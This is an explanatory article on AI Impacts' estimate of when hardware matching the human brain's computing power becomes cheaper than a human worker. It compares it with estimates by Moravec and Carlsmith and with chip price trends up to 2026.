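# AI Impacts' estimate of when affordable hardware matches the human brain

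## What did AI Impacts set out to date, and what had Moravec already said?

Human-level hardware is computing hardware that performs as many computations per second as a human brain, at no greater cost than a human. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* estimates when such hardware will arrive. The research group published this short page on 22 December 2017 and last updated it on 26 May 2020. It gave a 30% chance that human-level hardware already existed, a 45% chance that it would come by 2040 and a 25% chance that it would come later, but added that it was not confident about these estimates. "Already" means by about 2017, because the calculation uses that year's hardware prices.

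Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started AI Impacts in 2014, and Grace is its lead researcher. The group collects evidence for researchers, philanthropists and policy-makers on when human-level AI might arrive and what would follow.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of them a machine does per second. Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, in FLOP/s per dollar. It has risen so much over the decades that people usually count the gains in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A forecaster can use the rate of increase to estimate when enough computing to match a brain will cost as little as hiring a person.

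The brain's computing power is the difficult input to estimate because neurons do not do floating-point arithmetic. Researchers instead estimate the FLOP/s a computer would need to do what a brain does. AI Impacts allows for this by counting the brain's computations "under some natural interpretation" of the brain as a computer.

### Why the date might matter

AI needs software as well as hardware. AI Impacts calls software human-level if it can produce any human behavior while using hardware as efficiently as the brain does. Human-level software running on human-level hardware would do a person's work at the same price as a person. If hardware drives AI progress much more than software does, human-level AI should arrive at about the same time as human-level hardware. If software matters a good deal, the two dates are less closely linked, because better software can make up for weaker hardware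 and vice versa.

Grace (2015), in *How AI timelines are estimated*, illustrated the trade-off between software and hardware with two programs that play the board game Go. MoGo, the stronger program, needed enough hardware for 64 simulations to reach a given playing strength. The weaker FatMan needed 1,024 simulations to play as well, though each FatMan simulation probably took less computing. If intelligence in general works this way, the first human-level AI might use much more or much less hardware than a brain.

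How useful the date is for predicting human-level AI then depends on how much hardware better software can save. If even a great advance in software saves only a little hardware, good and mediocre programmers will both succeed at roughly the brain's level of hardware, and the date is a good guide. The date is little help if a small advance in software saves a lot of hardware. Grace knew of no strong evidence either way, and concluded that human-level AI was only moderately more likely around the time of human-level hardware than at other times.

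In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) argued that AI made little progress from 1960 to 1990 because the computing power available to AI programs barely grew. Throughout that period, a typical program ran at about 1 MIPS, or one million instructions per second (an older measure of speed than FLOP/s). Computers got far cheaper, but funding for each AI project shrank just as fast. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, and soon machines were recognizing speech and driving across the country.

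John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, had emphasized software over hardware in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He thought the computers of the day could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough, and he saw no guarantee that current ideas would suffice even with a billion times the processing power. But he granted that the shortest path might include a millionfold increase.

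The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, found a gap in Moravec's evidence. Progress had followed computer speed in chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought speed was the limit there. They worked instead on problems where they believed programs lacked knowledge, and Moravec's examples didn't show that faster machines would help with those. Moravec answered that human intuition needs both enormous speed and enormous stores of knowledge, but he still thought that, in the circumstances of the time, computer power determined how fast AI advanced.

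### From the retina to the brain

Moravec did not try to count what goes on inside neurons. He looked for a piece of nervous tissue whose job engineers had already learned to do by computer, and chose the retina, the thin layer at the back of the eye. It turns an image into about a million signals, each reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the scene, and it does so about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such detection. So:

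- 1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS, for the retina.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, and 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

Moravec's method has the advantage of not depending on any theory of the neuron, because the vision program only has to match the retina's combined output, whatever mechanisms produce it. The resulting estimate is correspondingly modest. It allows each of 100 billion neurons 1,000 instructions per second, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a neuron. His figure is for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

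Scaling from the retina to the whole brain is much less reliable than the arithmetic for the retina itself. In the same peer commentary, Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is flat and highly optimized, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute a good deal more. He made a rough estimate from the signals passing between columns of cortical cells and got 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. He also noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and scaling by that ratio would lower Moravec's figure by a factor of ten to a hundred. Moravec defended volume as the better measure because evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size. He accepted that the retina might do more or less computation per unit of volume than other brain tissue, so his estimate could be too high or too low.

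Moravec had one outside check on his estimate, which came from chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so for chess alone Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or 1/30 of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Kasparov and Deep Blue were nearly equal, which fits the estimate if Kasparov's brain, which did not evolve for chess, used 1/30 of its power for the game. Moravec found this plausible. The check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction. It is one estimate divided by the other, and a brain ten times as powerful using 1/300 of its power would fit equally well. But Grace concluded from chess that computers reached human level with far less hardware than a brain's worth, because people can program a chess player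 more efficiently than evolution did.

### A thousand dollars, some time in the 2020s

The largest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's target, and he expected their successors a decade later to pass it. He did not expect anyone to use them for AI, because they cost tens of millions of dollars and he saw no point in using one to make a single artificial human "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He thought machines with human abilities would make economic sense only once they cost less than humans, which he put at about $1,000 for the "brain".

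Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, extrapolated the trend in computer power to forecast a date in the 2020s. He put the personal computers of 1997 at over 100 MIPS, so they needed to become up to a million times more powerful, which takes about 20 doublings. Computer power had doubled every 18 months in the 1980s and was doubling every year by the time he wrote. Twenty doublings from 1997 end in 2027 at the slower pace and in 2017 at the faster one.

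This was far from his first date. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, set out how his expectations had changed over three decades:

| When he made the estimate | Method | Brain (operations per second) | Machine he had in mind | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching in neurons and in circuits | 10^12 | An Apollo-scale project costing a few billion dollars | In about 10 years |
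| End of the 1970s | The same | 10^12 | A supercomputer, with the effort of a weapons laboratory | In about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | Retina, scaled up by neuron count | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Higher estimates of the brain's computing power account for only a small part of the delay in the table. Those estimates rose by a factor of 100, while the budget fell from a few billion dollars to $1,000, a factor of several million. Moravec had given up first on a national AI project and then on an AI supercomputer, and each time he moved the date to when a smaller sum would be enough. *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976) shows how much the budget mattered. In it, he estimated that a million small computers at $1,000 each would match a brain, and that falling prices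 would cut the total from a billion dollars to a million within ten years.

After 2004, Moravec pushed the date back a little further. In *Rise of the Robots* (Scientific American, 2008), he scaled up from the retina by weight, taking the brain to be 75,000 times as heavy as the retina's processing circuitry. He again estimated that matching the brain would take about 100 million MIPS. Home computers then ran at about 10,000 MIPS. He allowed 20 or 30 years to close the gap and expected robots with human intellectual abilities by 2040.

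### What a brain cost in 2015

The AI Impacts work on hardware began by pricing other people's estimates. Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, first had to turn Moravec's instructions into FLOP/s. She used a formula that Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, of the Future of Humanity Institute, had fitted to data on past computers for their 2008 report on brain emulation:

millions of FLOP/s = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89

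By this conversion, 100 million MIPS is about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The conversion is rough, because the ratio between the two measures varied by at least a factor of 100 between computers. Grace was not very concerned about such errors, because she thought price-performance was improving tenfold every four years. At that rate, even a hundredfold error would move a date by only eight years.

An hour's use of 1 FLOP/s of hardware cost around 10^-13 dollars by her estimate. Moravec's brain therefore cost about $3 an hour to run. She priced four other brain-compute estimates in the same way, and worked out when each would fall to $100 an hour, the cost of a well-paid worker:

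| Estimate | Brain (FLOP/s) | Cost per hour in 2015 | Year it reaches $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10^13 | $3 | About 2009 |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | $1,000 | About 2019 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 10^18 | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrophysiology | 10^22 | $1 billion | 2043 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolism | 10^25 | $1 trillion | 2055 |

The second row gives the estimate of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. In a Forbes article excerpted in Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), he estimated that matching the function of all the brain's regions would take 10 quadrillion (10^16) calculations a second, and he expected that much computing to cost $1,000 by around 2020. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and relied on rapid progress in brain scanning to supply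 the software by the end of the 2020s.

Sandberg and Bostrom's figures are much higher because they estimated what it would take to emulate a brain, that is, to simulate its parts closely enough that the whole behaves like the original. The computing power needed depends on the level of detail. At 10^18 FLOP/s, the computer tracks the firing of each neuron and the state of its connections. At 10^22, it divides every neuron into thousands of compartments and tracks the electrical state of each, and at 10^25 it also tracks their chemistry. Moravec wanted only a program that does the brain's job, using whatever shortcuts a programmer can find. This difference accounts for most of the gap between $3 and $1 trillion an hour, so a reader who thinks an AI need not copy the brain's biology has reason to disregard the bottom rows.

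If Moravec's figure was right, human-level hardware had cost less than a $100-an-hour worker since about 2009, yet robots had not taken over the work. Grace wrote that if the estimate and her prices were both correct, and software was only a minor factor, "we would already be in the robot revolution", so at least one of those assumptions had to be wrong. The date is therefore also useful for testing the view that hardware is all that matters, which we could rule out if we were sure the world had passed human-level hardware uneventfully.

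Grace's prices agreed fairly well with Moravec's own chart of computing costs, but he expected human-level machines in the 2020s, while she found that the hardware was already affordable. They differed because Moravec used a $1,000 threshold. A $1,000 machine that lasts three years and works 40 hours a week costs $0.16 an hour, and a worker's replacement could earn at least several hundred times that. If it ran around the clock for three years, a machine that replaced a $50-an-hour worker would be worth about $1 million. Somebody would surely build one at that price, and if computing gets ten times cheaper every four years, the price falls from $1 million to $1,000 in 12 years. As Grace had pointed out two months earlier, a very low threshold gives a date by which AI would surely be affordable, but not a good middle estimate.

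Moravec had faced a similar objection in 1998. David Villa, another contributor to the peer commentary, suggested that a $20 million machine would be worth buying just to prove that human-level AI was possible, and that a slightly larger one might exceed human intelligence. Moravec replied that the true cost would be hundreds of millions of dollars, and that nobody with that much money saw enough chance of a return. That was a fair description of AI funding in 1998, but it depended on investors' beliefs, which can change much faster than hardware improves.

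The 2017 page follows Grace in using a human wage to set the price at which hardware matching the brain counts as affordable. For the brain's performance, AI Impacts used its own estimate rather than any of those in the table. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace 2015) had derived that estimate from the rate at which neurons pass signals to one another.

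## How did AI Impacts get from the brain to a date?

AI Impacts calculated the date from three inputs: how much computing a dollar must buy for hardware that matches the brain to cost no more than a human, how much computing a dollar bought in 2017, and how fast that amount was growing. The first input depends on the brain estimate.

### Counting the signals between neurons

Grace and Christiano, whom ScienceAlert credits with the brain estimate, measured communication instead of computation. They used a supercomputer benchmark called traversed edges per second, or TEPS. A computer taking this test builds a large random network of points joined by links (the "edges") and searches outward through it from a starting point. Its score is the number of links it follows per second. A brain can't take the test, but it is already a network, in which neurons are the points and synapses, the junctions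 between neurons, are the links. When a neuron fires, it sends a signal called a spike across its synapses. So:

brain's TEPS = number of synapses × average spikes per second

AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* (2015) estimates the number of synapses in the brain from the number in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The neocortex has about 20 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each, or 1.4 × 10^14 synapses. It makes up about 80% of the brain's volume but uses 44% of its energy. If the number of synapses is proportional to volume, the whole brain has about 1.3 times as many as the neocortex, and if it is proportional to energy use, about 2.3 times as many. That gives 1.8 × 10^14 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses for the whole brain.

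The firing rate is much less certain. The best guess in AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* is 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, though popular websites give figures as high as 200. One argument for the low figure is that spikes take energy, and the neocortex uses only enough for its average neuron to fire about 0.16 times a second. The rest of the brain uses more energy for its size, so the average for the whole brain is higher, at 0.29. If neurons in the neocortex fire once a second, which is about the most that seems likely, the whole-brain average is 1.8.

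In recordings from the visual cortex of cats and macaques, neurons fired 3 to 18 times per second. But experimenters tend to miss neurons that rarely fire, and these may be 90% of the total, so AI Impacts divided the recorded rates by ten. The result agrees with the energy argument, though the group considered both arguments relatively weak.

Multiplying the two low figures gives 0.18 × 10^14 TEPS, and multiplying the two high ones gives 6.4 × 10^14. The high end is about 36 times the low end, mostly because of the wide range of firing rates. The best computer on the benchmark at the time, IBM's Sequoia, reached 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, so Grace put the brain at about 1 to 30 times Sequoia's performance.

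AI Impacts chose to measure the brain's communication partly because spikes, which carry most of its long-distance communication, are much easier to count than its operations. The count is also fairly independent of the estimates by Moravec, Kurzweil, and Sandberg and Bostrom, who had all looked at computation.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) argues that communication may also be what limits the brain. Large computers often use more resources to move data than to do arithmetic, and the problem gets worse with size because connections multiply faster than processors. The group estimated that the brain uses at least 10% of its energy for communication, and reasoned that evolution would have used this energy for something else if communication were not valuable. This evidence is suggestive at best, since a 10% share would leave most of the energy for other things.

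To compare brains with computers in this way, AI Impacts had to make several assumptions:

- A spike crossing a synapse is equivalent to a computer following one link. A spike might carry more information than that, for example in its exact timing, but one author expected this to make a difference of less than about a factor of two.
- Communication inside neurons doesn't count, though Sandberg and Bostrom's more detailed emulations include it.
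- Synapses carry spikes at the average rate at which neurons fire. If busy neurons have more synapses than quiet ones, the true total is higher.
- The shape of the network makes little difference. The benchmark's networks have up to 2 × 10^12 points with about 32 links each, while the brain has 10^11 neurons with 3,600 to 6,400 links each. AI Impacts expected this to matter little because the time a search takes depends mainly on the total number of links.

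### From signals to FLOP/s

Hardware prices are usually per FLOP/s, so the next step was to convert. For AI Impacts' *The cost of TEPS*, the group took the top eight computers in the Graph 500, which ranks machines by TEPS, and looked up their FLOP/s in the older Top 500 list. Many had used only some of their processor cores for the TEPS test (China's Tianhe-2 used 6%), so the group scaled down their FLOP/s to match. The median machine had 1.9 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* applies this ratio to the brain:

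- Low estimate: 18,000 billion TEPS ÷ 1.9 = about 9,500 trillion FLOP/s, or roughly 1 × 10^16 FLOP/s.
- High estimate: 640,000 billion TEPS ÷ 1.9 = about 337,000 trillion FLOP/s, or 34 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

AI Impacts said it had not investigated whether the brain's ratio of TEPS to FLOP/s is similar to a computer's. The ratio varies even among supercomputers. Graph500 lists Fugaku, a Japanese machine from 2020, at 204,068 billion TEPS, and TOP500 (2026) lists it at 442,000 trillion FLOP/s. That is 0.46 billion TEPS per trillion FLOP/s, about a quarter of the earlier median. At Fugaku's ratio, the same number of spikes converts to 4 × 10^16 to 140 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The converted figure is therefore best read as the arithmetic speed of a supercomputer that communicates as fast as a brain. The brain itself may do much more or much less arithmetic.

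### What a wage buys

AI Impacts assumed that a human earns very roughly $100 an hour and that computing hardware lasts about three years. Three years is about 26,300 hours, so hardware that costs as much per hour as a human can cost $2.6 million to buy. Dividing the brain's FLOP/s by this budget gives the target, H:

- Low: 1 × 10^16 ÷ $2.6 million = 0.4 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar.
- High: 34 × 10^16 ÷ $2.6 million = 13 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar.

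The budget assumes the machine has useful work day and night. Someone who works 40 hours a week at $100 an hour earns about $620,000 in three years. If the hardware had to cost no more than one full-time employee, the target would be about four times as high.

### What a dollar bought in 2017

In November 2017, a billion FLOP/s cost between $0.03 and $3, according to AI Impacts' *Current FLOPS prices*. A dollar therefore bought 0.3 billion to 30 billion FLOP/s, which is C in the calculation. Graphics cards, whose chips do many similar operations at once, were the cheapest source.

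This range is wider than the one for the brain, even though graphics card prices are public. This is partly because the speeds were theoretical maximums, which can be up to ten times too high. Allowing for this gave a real price of $0.03 to $0.30. But in 2015 the group had estimated $3 for graphics cards. It didn't believe that hardware had improved so much in two years and couldn't fully explain the difference, so it kept $3 as the upper limit. Power and the other parts of the computer would add only tens of percent to these prices.

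A more serious difficulty is that the brain estimate uses a ratio of TEPS to FLOP/s from supercomputers, while the price comes from graphics cards. Supercomputers cost about $3 per billion FLOP/s, a hundred times the lowest price for graphics cards. Some of the extra money presumably pays for fast connections between processors, which matter because TEPS measures how well a machine communicates. AI Impacts found a graphics chip with about 1 billion TEPS per trillion FLOP/s, which suggests that a similar ratio holds for smaller machines. But it would take 10,000 chips of that speed to reach even the low estimate for the brain, and they would also have to communicate with one another quickly enough.

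Grace had avoided this problem in 2015 by pricing TEPS directly. A billion TEPS on Sequoia cost $0.26 an hour, so matching the brain's TEPS would cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour, or 47 to 1,700 times the cost of a $100-an-hour worker. Grace expected that if prices fell tenfold every four years, the cost would reach $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years, between 2022 and 2029.

### How fast prices were falling

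Under the older rule, price-performance rose tenfold about every four years, or 78% a year. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) bases this on data from the economist William Nordhaus, from Sandberg and Bostrom, from Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber, and from a table on Wikipedia. All four sources showed a tenfold rise every 3.5 to 4 years in recent decades. However, two of them drew on Moravec's figures, and only the Wikipedia table, which AI Impacts found dubious, gave a recent rate in FLOP/s. In Sandberg and Bostrom's data, which go back to the 1940s, FLOP/s per dollar grew tenfold only every 7.7 years.

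In *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017), AI Impacts checked whether the four-year pace had continued. It collected launch prices and theoretical single-precision speeds (using 32 bits per number) for Nvidia and AMD graphics cards and Intel's similar Xeon Phi processors. The best price-performance had risen by between half an order of magnitude in eight years and a full order of magnitude in ten, or tenfold every 10 to 16 years.

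AI Impacts also used data from Passmark, which publishes prices and results from its own speed test. The group retrieved old copies of Passmark's list of the best-value graphics cards from the Internet Archive. The top scores appeared and disappeared in a way that suggested errors, so the group tracked the 95th percentile of the top 50 instead. Value for money at that level doubled every 3.7 years, or rose tenfold every 12 years. This supports the slower rate, because Passmark measures performance itself instead of relying on manufacturers' specifications.

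Neither dataset shows progress slowing down. Progress was about equally slow from 2011 to 2017, and seems to have slowed only when compared with older data that used other measures. Grace (2017) thought the change of measures probably didn't explain this, but she was still confused by the numbers. Despite the slower progress, hardware often looked much cheaper than the old trend would have predicted, possibly because the data had missed a burst of faster growth. AI Impacts also warned that it had looked for errors mainly when a result was unbelievable, so any remaining errors probably favored believable results.

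The calculation allows for both rates by using an annual growth factor, R, that ranges from 1.16 (tenfold about every 16 years) to 1.78 (tenfold every four years). Epoch AI, a research group, has since estimated growth of about 49% a year for AI chips, which falls within this range.

### The formula and what moves it

If price-performance grows by a factor of R every year, a dollar will buy C × R^T FLOP/s after T years. Setting this equal to H and solving for T gives:

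T = log(H ÷ C) ÷ log(R)

The earliest date combines the low target with the cheapest hardware, and the latest date combines the high target with the most expensive:

- Earliest: log(0.4 × 10^10 ÷ 30 × 10^9) ÷ log(1.16) = −14 years.
- Latest: log(13 × 10^10 ÷ 0.3 × 10^9) ÷ log(1.16) = 41 years.

AI Impacts therefore got a range of 2003 to 2058, counting from 2017. Both ends use the slow growth rate, which makes the range as wide as possible. The next table gives T in years at three growth rates, and includes a middle case using the geometric mean of each range.

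| Case | H ÷ C | R = 1.16 (tenfold in about 16 years) | R = 1.26 (tenfold in 10 years) | R = 1.78 (tenfold in 4 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low target, cheapest hardware | 0.13 | −14 | −9 | −3.5 |
| Middle of both ranges | 7.6 | 14 | 9 | 3.5 |
| High target, most expensive hardware | 433 | 41 | 26 | 10.5 |

At the old, faster rate of progress, the whole range narrows to about 2013 to 2028. The middle case falls around 2020 at that rate and around 2031 at the slower one.

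The growth rate, R, doesn't affect whether human-level hardware already existed in 2017, because T is negative whenever C is greater than H. With this range for the brain, such hardware existed only if a billion FLOP/s cost less than about $0.25. Graphics cards may have been that cheap, but supercomputers, at $3 per billion FLOP/s, were not. At the supercomputer price, even the low end of the range was 17 years away at the slow growth rate, or 4.5 years away at the fast one.

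The 2003 date is also too early by AI Impacts' own account of past prices. In the most favorable case, hardware in 2017 was 7.5 times better than it needed to be. At the slow rate of a tenfold improvement every 16 years, that gain would have taken 14 years, which gives 2003. But the data for the slow rate begin around 2011, and before then price-performance was rising tenfold every four years. Using the slow rate back to 2011 and the faster rate before that gives a date of about 2009.

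Without the unexplained $3 price, the most expensive hardware would cost $0.30 per billion FLOP/s, and the latest date would be about 25 years after 2017 instead of 41. Any tenfold error in the brain estimate, the budget or the price moves the date by about 16 years at the slow rate of price decline and four years at the fast one.

### From ranges to probabilities

The extreme dates are unlikely because they require all the inputs to be at their most favorable values at once, or all at their least favorable. AI Impacts therefore repeated the calculation with a probability distribution for each input. With the same range for the brain, this gave −14 to 22 years, or 2003 to 2039. A very wide set of estimates for human-level hardware gave −31 to 99 years, or 1986 to 2116. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ enough to produce such a spread. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware*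 (2015) gives a range of 10^13.5 to 10^25 FLOP/s.

These calculations gave a 20% to 40% chance that human-level hardware already existed. For its final probabilities, AI Impacts weighted the narrower brain estimates at 60% and the wider ones at 40%. If one calculation gave 20% and the other 40%, the weighted average is 28% or 32%, depending on which was which, so the published 30% is a fair rounding.

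The weights matter more for the 25% chance of a date after 2040. The upper end of the narrower calculation is 2039, so most of that 25% must come from the wider one. Someone who is confident that an AI needs no more than 34 × 10^16 FLOP/s to match a brain should put the chance of a date after 2040 well below 25%, while someone who thinks an AI would have to copy the brain's chemistry should put it much higher. The 60/40 split is a judgment about which brain estimates to believe, and more accurate hardware prices would do little to settle it.

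### Nearly the same target as Moravec's

Moravec's target was a brain's worth of computing, about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, for $1,000. That is 3 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar, which is within AI Impacts' range of 0.4 × 10^10 to 13 × 10^10.

The two targets are close because two large differences nearly cancel. AI Impacts' estimate for the brain is about 330 to 11,000 times Moravec's, and its budget is 2,600 times his. This table gives the target for each combination of brain estimate and budget, in FLOP/s per dollar:

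| Brain estimate | Budget of $1,000 | Budget of $2.6 million |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec: 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^10 | 0.001 × 10^10 |
| AI Impacts: 1 to 34 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 1,000 to 34,000 × 10^10 | 0.4 to 13 × 10^10 |

The agreement is a coincidence and doesn't make either target more credible. The brain estimates depend on biology and programming, and the budgets depend on what a machine's work is worth, so a reader could accept Moravec's brain estimate and AI Impacts' budget. In that case, even the most expensive hardware in AI Impacts' range for 2017 was about 26 times better than necessary. With AI Impacts' brain estimate and Moravec's $1,000 budget, human-level hardware was 10 to 24 years away in 2017 at the fast rate of progress, and 39 to 94 years away at the slow one.

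## Has hardware reached the brain's level by the 2017 definition?

By the end of 2025, AI chips were well inside AI Impacts' target range for human-level hardware if they used 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI estimates that the chips companies bought in the last quarter of that year averaged 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second for each dollar. A chip's bit-operations are its operations per second times the number of bits in each number. So for 16-bit numbers:

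1.4 × 10^12 ÷ 16 = about 9 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar

AI Impacts' target was 0.4 to 13 × 10^10. The average chip therefore reached about 20 times the low target but fell a third short of the high one. Epoch AI doesn't compare chips with brains, and it didn't make the conversion to 16 bits. That conversion gives a slightly high figure, because some of the newest chips are built mainly for even shorter numbers and do fewer 16-bit operations than it implies.

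AI Impacts' budget of $2.6 million would have bought 100 H100s, Nvidia's main data-center chip of 2023 and 2024, at their 2025 price of $26,000 each. Together they do about 10^17 16-bit FLOP/s, which is within the range of 1 to 34 × 10^16 FLOP/s that AI Impacts gives for the brain.

### Why precision matters

AI Impacts used 32-bit speeds for its 2017 prices, and AI chips are much slower at 32 bits than with shorter numbers. Shorter numbers need simpler circuits and take less time to move. Multiplying grids of numbers is most of the work of running an AI model, and AI chips also have special circuits that do this for numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Full 32-bit arithmetic can't use these circuits.

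The next table compares the H100 with the GeForce RTX 3080, a gaming card that Nvidia launched in September 2020. The speeds are the maximums in Nvidia's specifications.

| Chip | Price | Trillion FLOP/s at 32 bits | Per dollar | Trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits | Per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $26,000 (2025) | 67 | 0.26 × 10^10 | 989 | 3.8 × 10^10 |
| RTX 3080 | $699 (2020) | 29.8 | 4.3 × 10^10 | 59.5 | 8.5 × 10^10 |

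The H100 misses even the low target at 32 bits, but it is 15 times as fast at 16 bits, which puts it within the range. That speedup equals almost seven years of progress at the recent rate.

The gaming card is inside the range at either precision. AI Impacts had based its lowest prices on graphics cards at 32-bit precision, so by its method hardware passed the middle of the target range (about 2.3 × 10^10) by September 2020. But matching the low estimate for the brain would take 336 of these cards, and Nvidia didn't design them to work together in such numbers. Buyers pay much more for an H100 partly because it has more memory and faster links to other chips.

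16-bit precision seems the more sensible choice for a machine that does a brain's work, since AI models already run at that precision or lower.

Epoch AI's prices cover the chip or the card it sits on, but not the rest of the server or the electricity, and its speeds are theoretical maximums. If the average chip in 2025 ran at a tenth of its maximum speed, the worst case AI Impacts considered in 2017, a dollar would buy 0.9 × 10^10 FLOP/s. If servers and electricity then doubled the cost, a dollar would buy about 0.4 × 10^10 FLOP/s, just enough for the low target.

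Some chips appear to offer more computation per dollar than an ordinary buyer would get. Google's TPU v6e reaches 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, or 22 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar at 16 bits, which is above the whole target range. But Epoch AI's price for it is what Google pays its manufacturing partners, which excludes the profit Google would add if it sold the chip to a customer.

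### Growth since 2017

AI Impacts allowed for price-performance to grow by a factor of 1.16 to 1.78 a year. Later estimates all fall within that range. Epoch AI studied 470 graphics cards released from 2006 to 2021, and also summarized Asya Bergal's 2019 work for AI Impacts on graphics cards. The growth factors below are calculated from the doubling times.

| Estimate | What it measures | Doubling time (years) | Growth factor per year |
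|---|---|---|---|
| Bergal, 2019 | 32-bit | 4.4 | 1.17 |
| Bergal, 2019 | 16-bit | 3.0 | 1.26 |
| Bergal, 2019 | 16-bit, multiplying and adding in one step | 1.8 | 1.47 |
| Epoch AI, 2006 to 2021 | 32-bit | 2.46 | 1.33 |
| Epoch AI, 2006 to 2021 | 16-bit | 2.30 | 1.35 |
| Epoch AI, 2006 to 2021 | 32-bit, best card each month | 2.95 | 1.26 |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Bit-operations, AI chips | 1.7 | 1.49 |

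Judging by Bergal's figures, most of the fast progress seems to have come from lower precision. But Epoch AI found almost the same rate at 32 and 16 bits, and pointed out that Bergal's fastest figure was based on only nine data points. Epoch AI's own 16-bit rate is also uncertain, because it had 16-bit speeds and prices for only 91 cards.

AI Impacts' slow rate was probably too slow. Its middle case needed hardware to become 7.6 times better than in 2017, which would take 14 years at that rate, a factor of 1.16 per year. It would take about seven years at Epoch AI's 32-bit rate and about five at the recent rate for AI chips, so hardware would reach that level between 2022 and 2024.

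Recent growth has been uneven. Price-performance rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, offers about 37 times as many bit-operations per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, which also works out at about 49% a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave 49% as the rate since 2023. If that rate held through 2026, the average chip reached the high target of 13 × 10^10 at about the end of that year.

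### A lower estimate for the brain

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reached a lower central figure than AI Impacts. Joseph Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, wrote the study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) after consulting more than 30 experts. He wanted to know how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any task a brain can do, given the right software. He considered four methods:

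- **Modeling the brain's mechanisms.** If each spike that crosses a synapse takes about one FLOP to model, and the model of each neuron is simple, the brain needs 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s. Allowing about 100 FLOP per spike, to cover learning and the processing inside a neuron's branches, gives 10^15 to 10^17.
- **Scaling up from one part.** This is Moravec's method. Newer neural-network models of the retina give 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain, far above Moravec's figure. Carlsmith gave this method less weight, partly because the networks may do much more arithmetic than the retina's job requires.
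- **Physical limits on energy.** Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every useful step in the brain erases at least one bit, and one FLOP can stand in for each step, then 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough. Carlsmith found both assumptions plausible, but physics doesn't guarantee them.
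- **Communication.** This method uses the amount of information moving around the brain as evidence of how much it computes. AI Impacts' TEPS estimate is one example.

Carlsmith relied mainly on the first method and found 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and put the chance that a computer needs more than 10^21 at under 10%.

Dividing these figures by the $2.6 million budget gives new targets. The last column uses the average chip at the end of 2025, running at 16-bit precision.

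| FLOP/s for the brain | Target (FLOP/s per dollar) | Did 2017 hardware meet it? | Average chip, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 4 × 10^6 | Yes | 23,000 times better than needed |
| 10^15 | 4 × 10^8 | Yes, except at the highest price | 230 times better than needed |
| 10^17 | 4 × 10^10 | No | About twice as good as needed |
| 10^21 | 4 × 10^14 | No | 4,400 times too expensive |

At 10^15 FLOP/s, 2017 hardware misses the target only at AI Impacts' unexplained upper price of $3 per billion FLOP/s, and it misses narrowly. Carlsmith's example is Nvidia's V100, which did about 10^14 FLOP/s for about $10,000. Ten of them would reach 10^15 FLOP/s for about $100,000, a small fraction of the budget. So if Carlsmith is right, human-level hardware more likely than not existed by 2017, whereas AI Impacts gave that a 30% chance.

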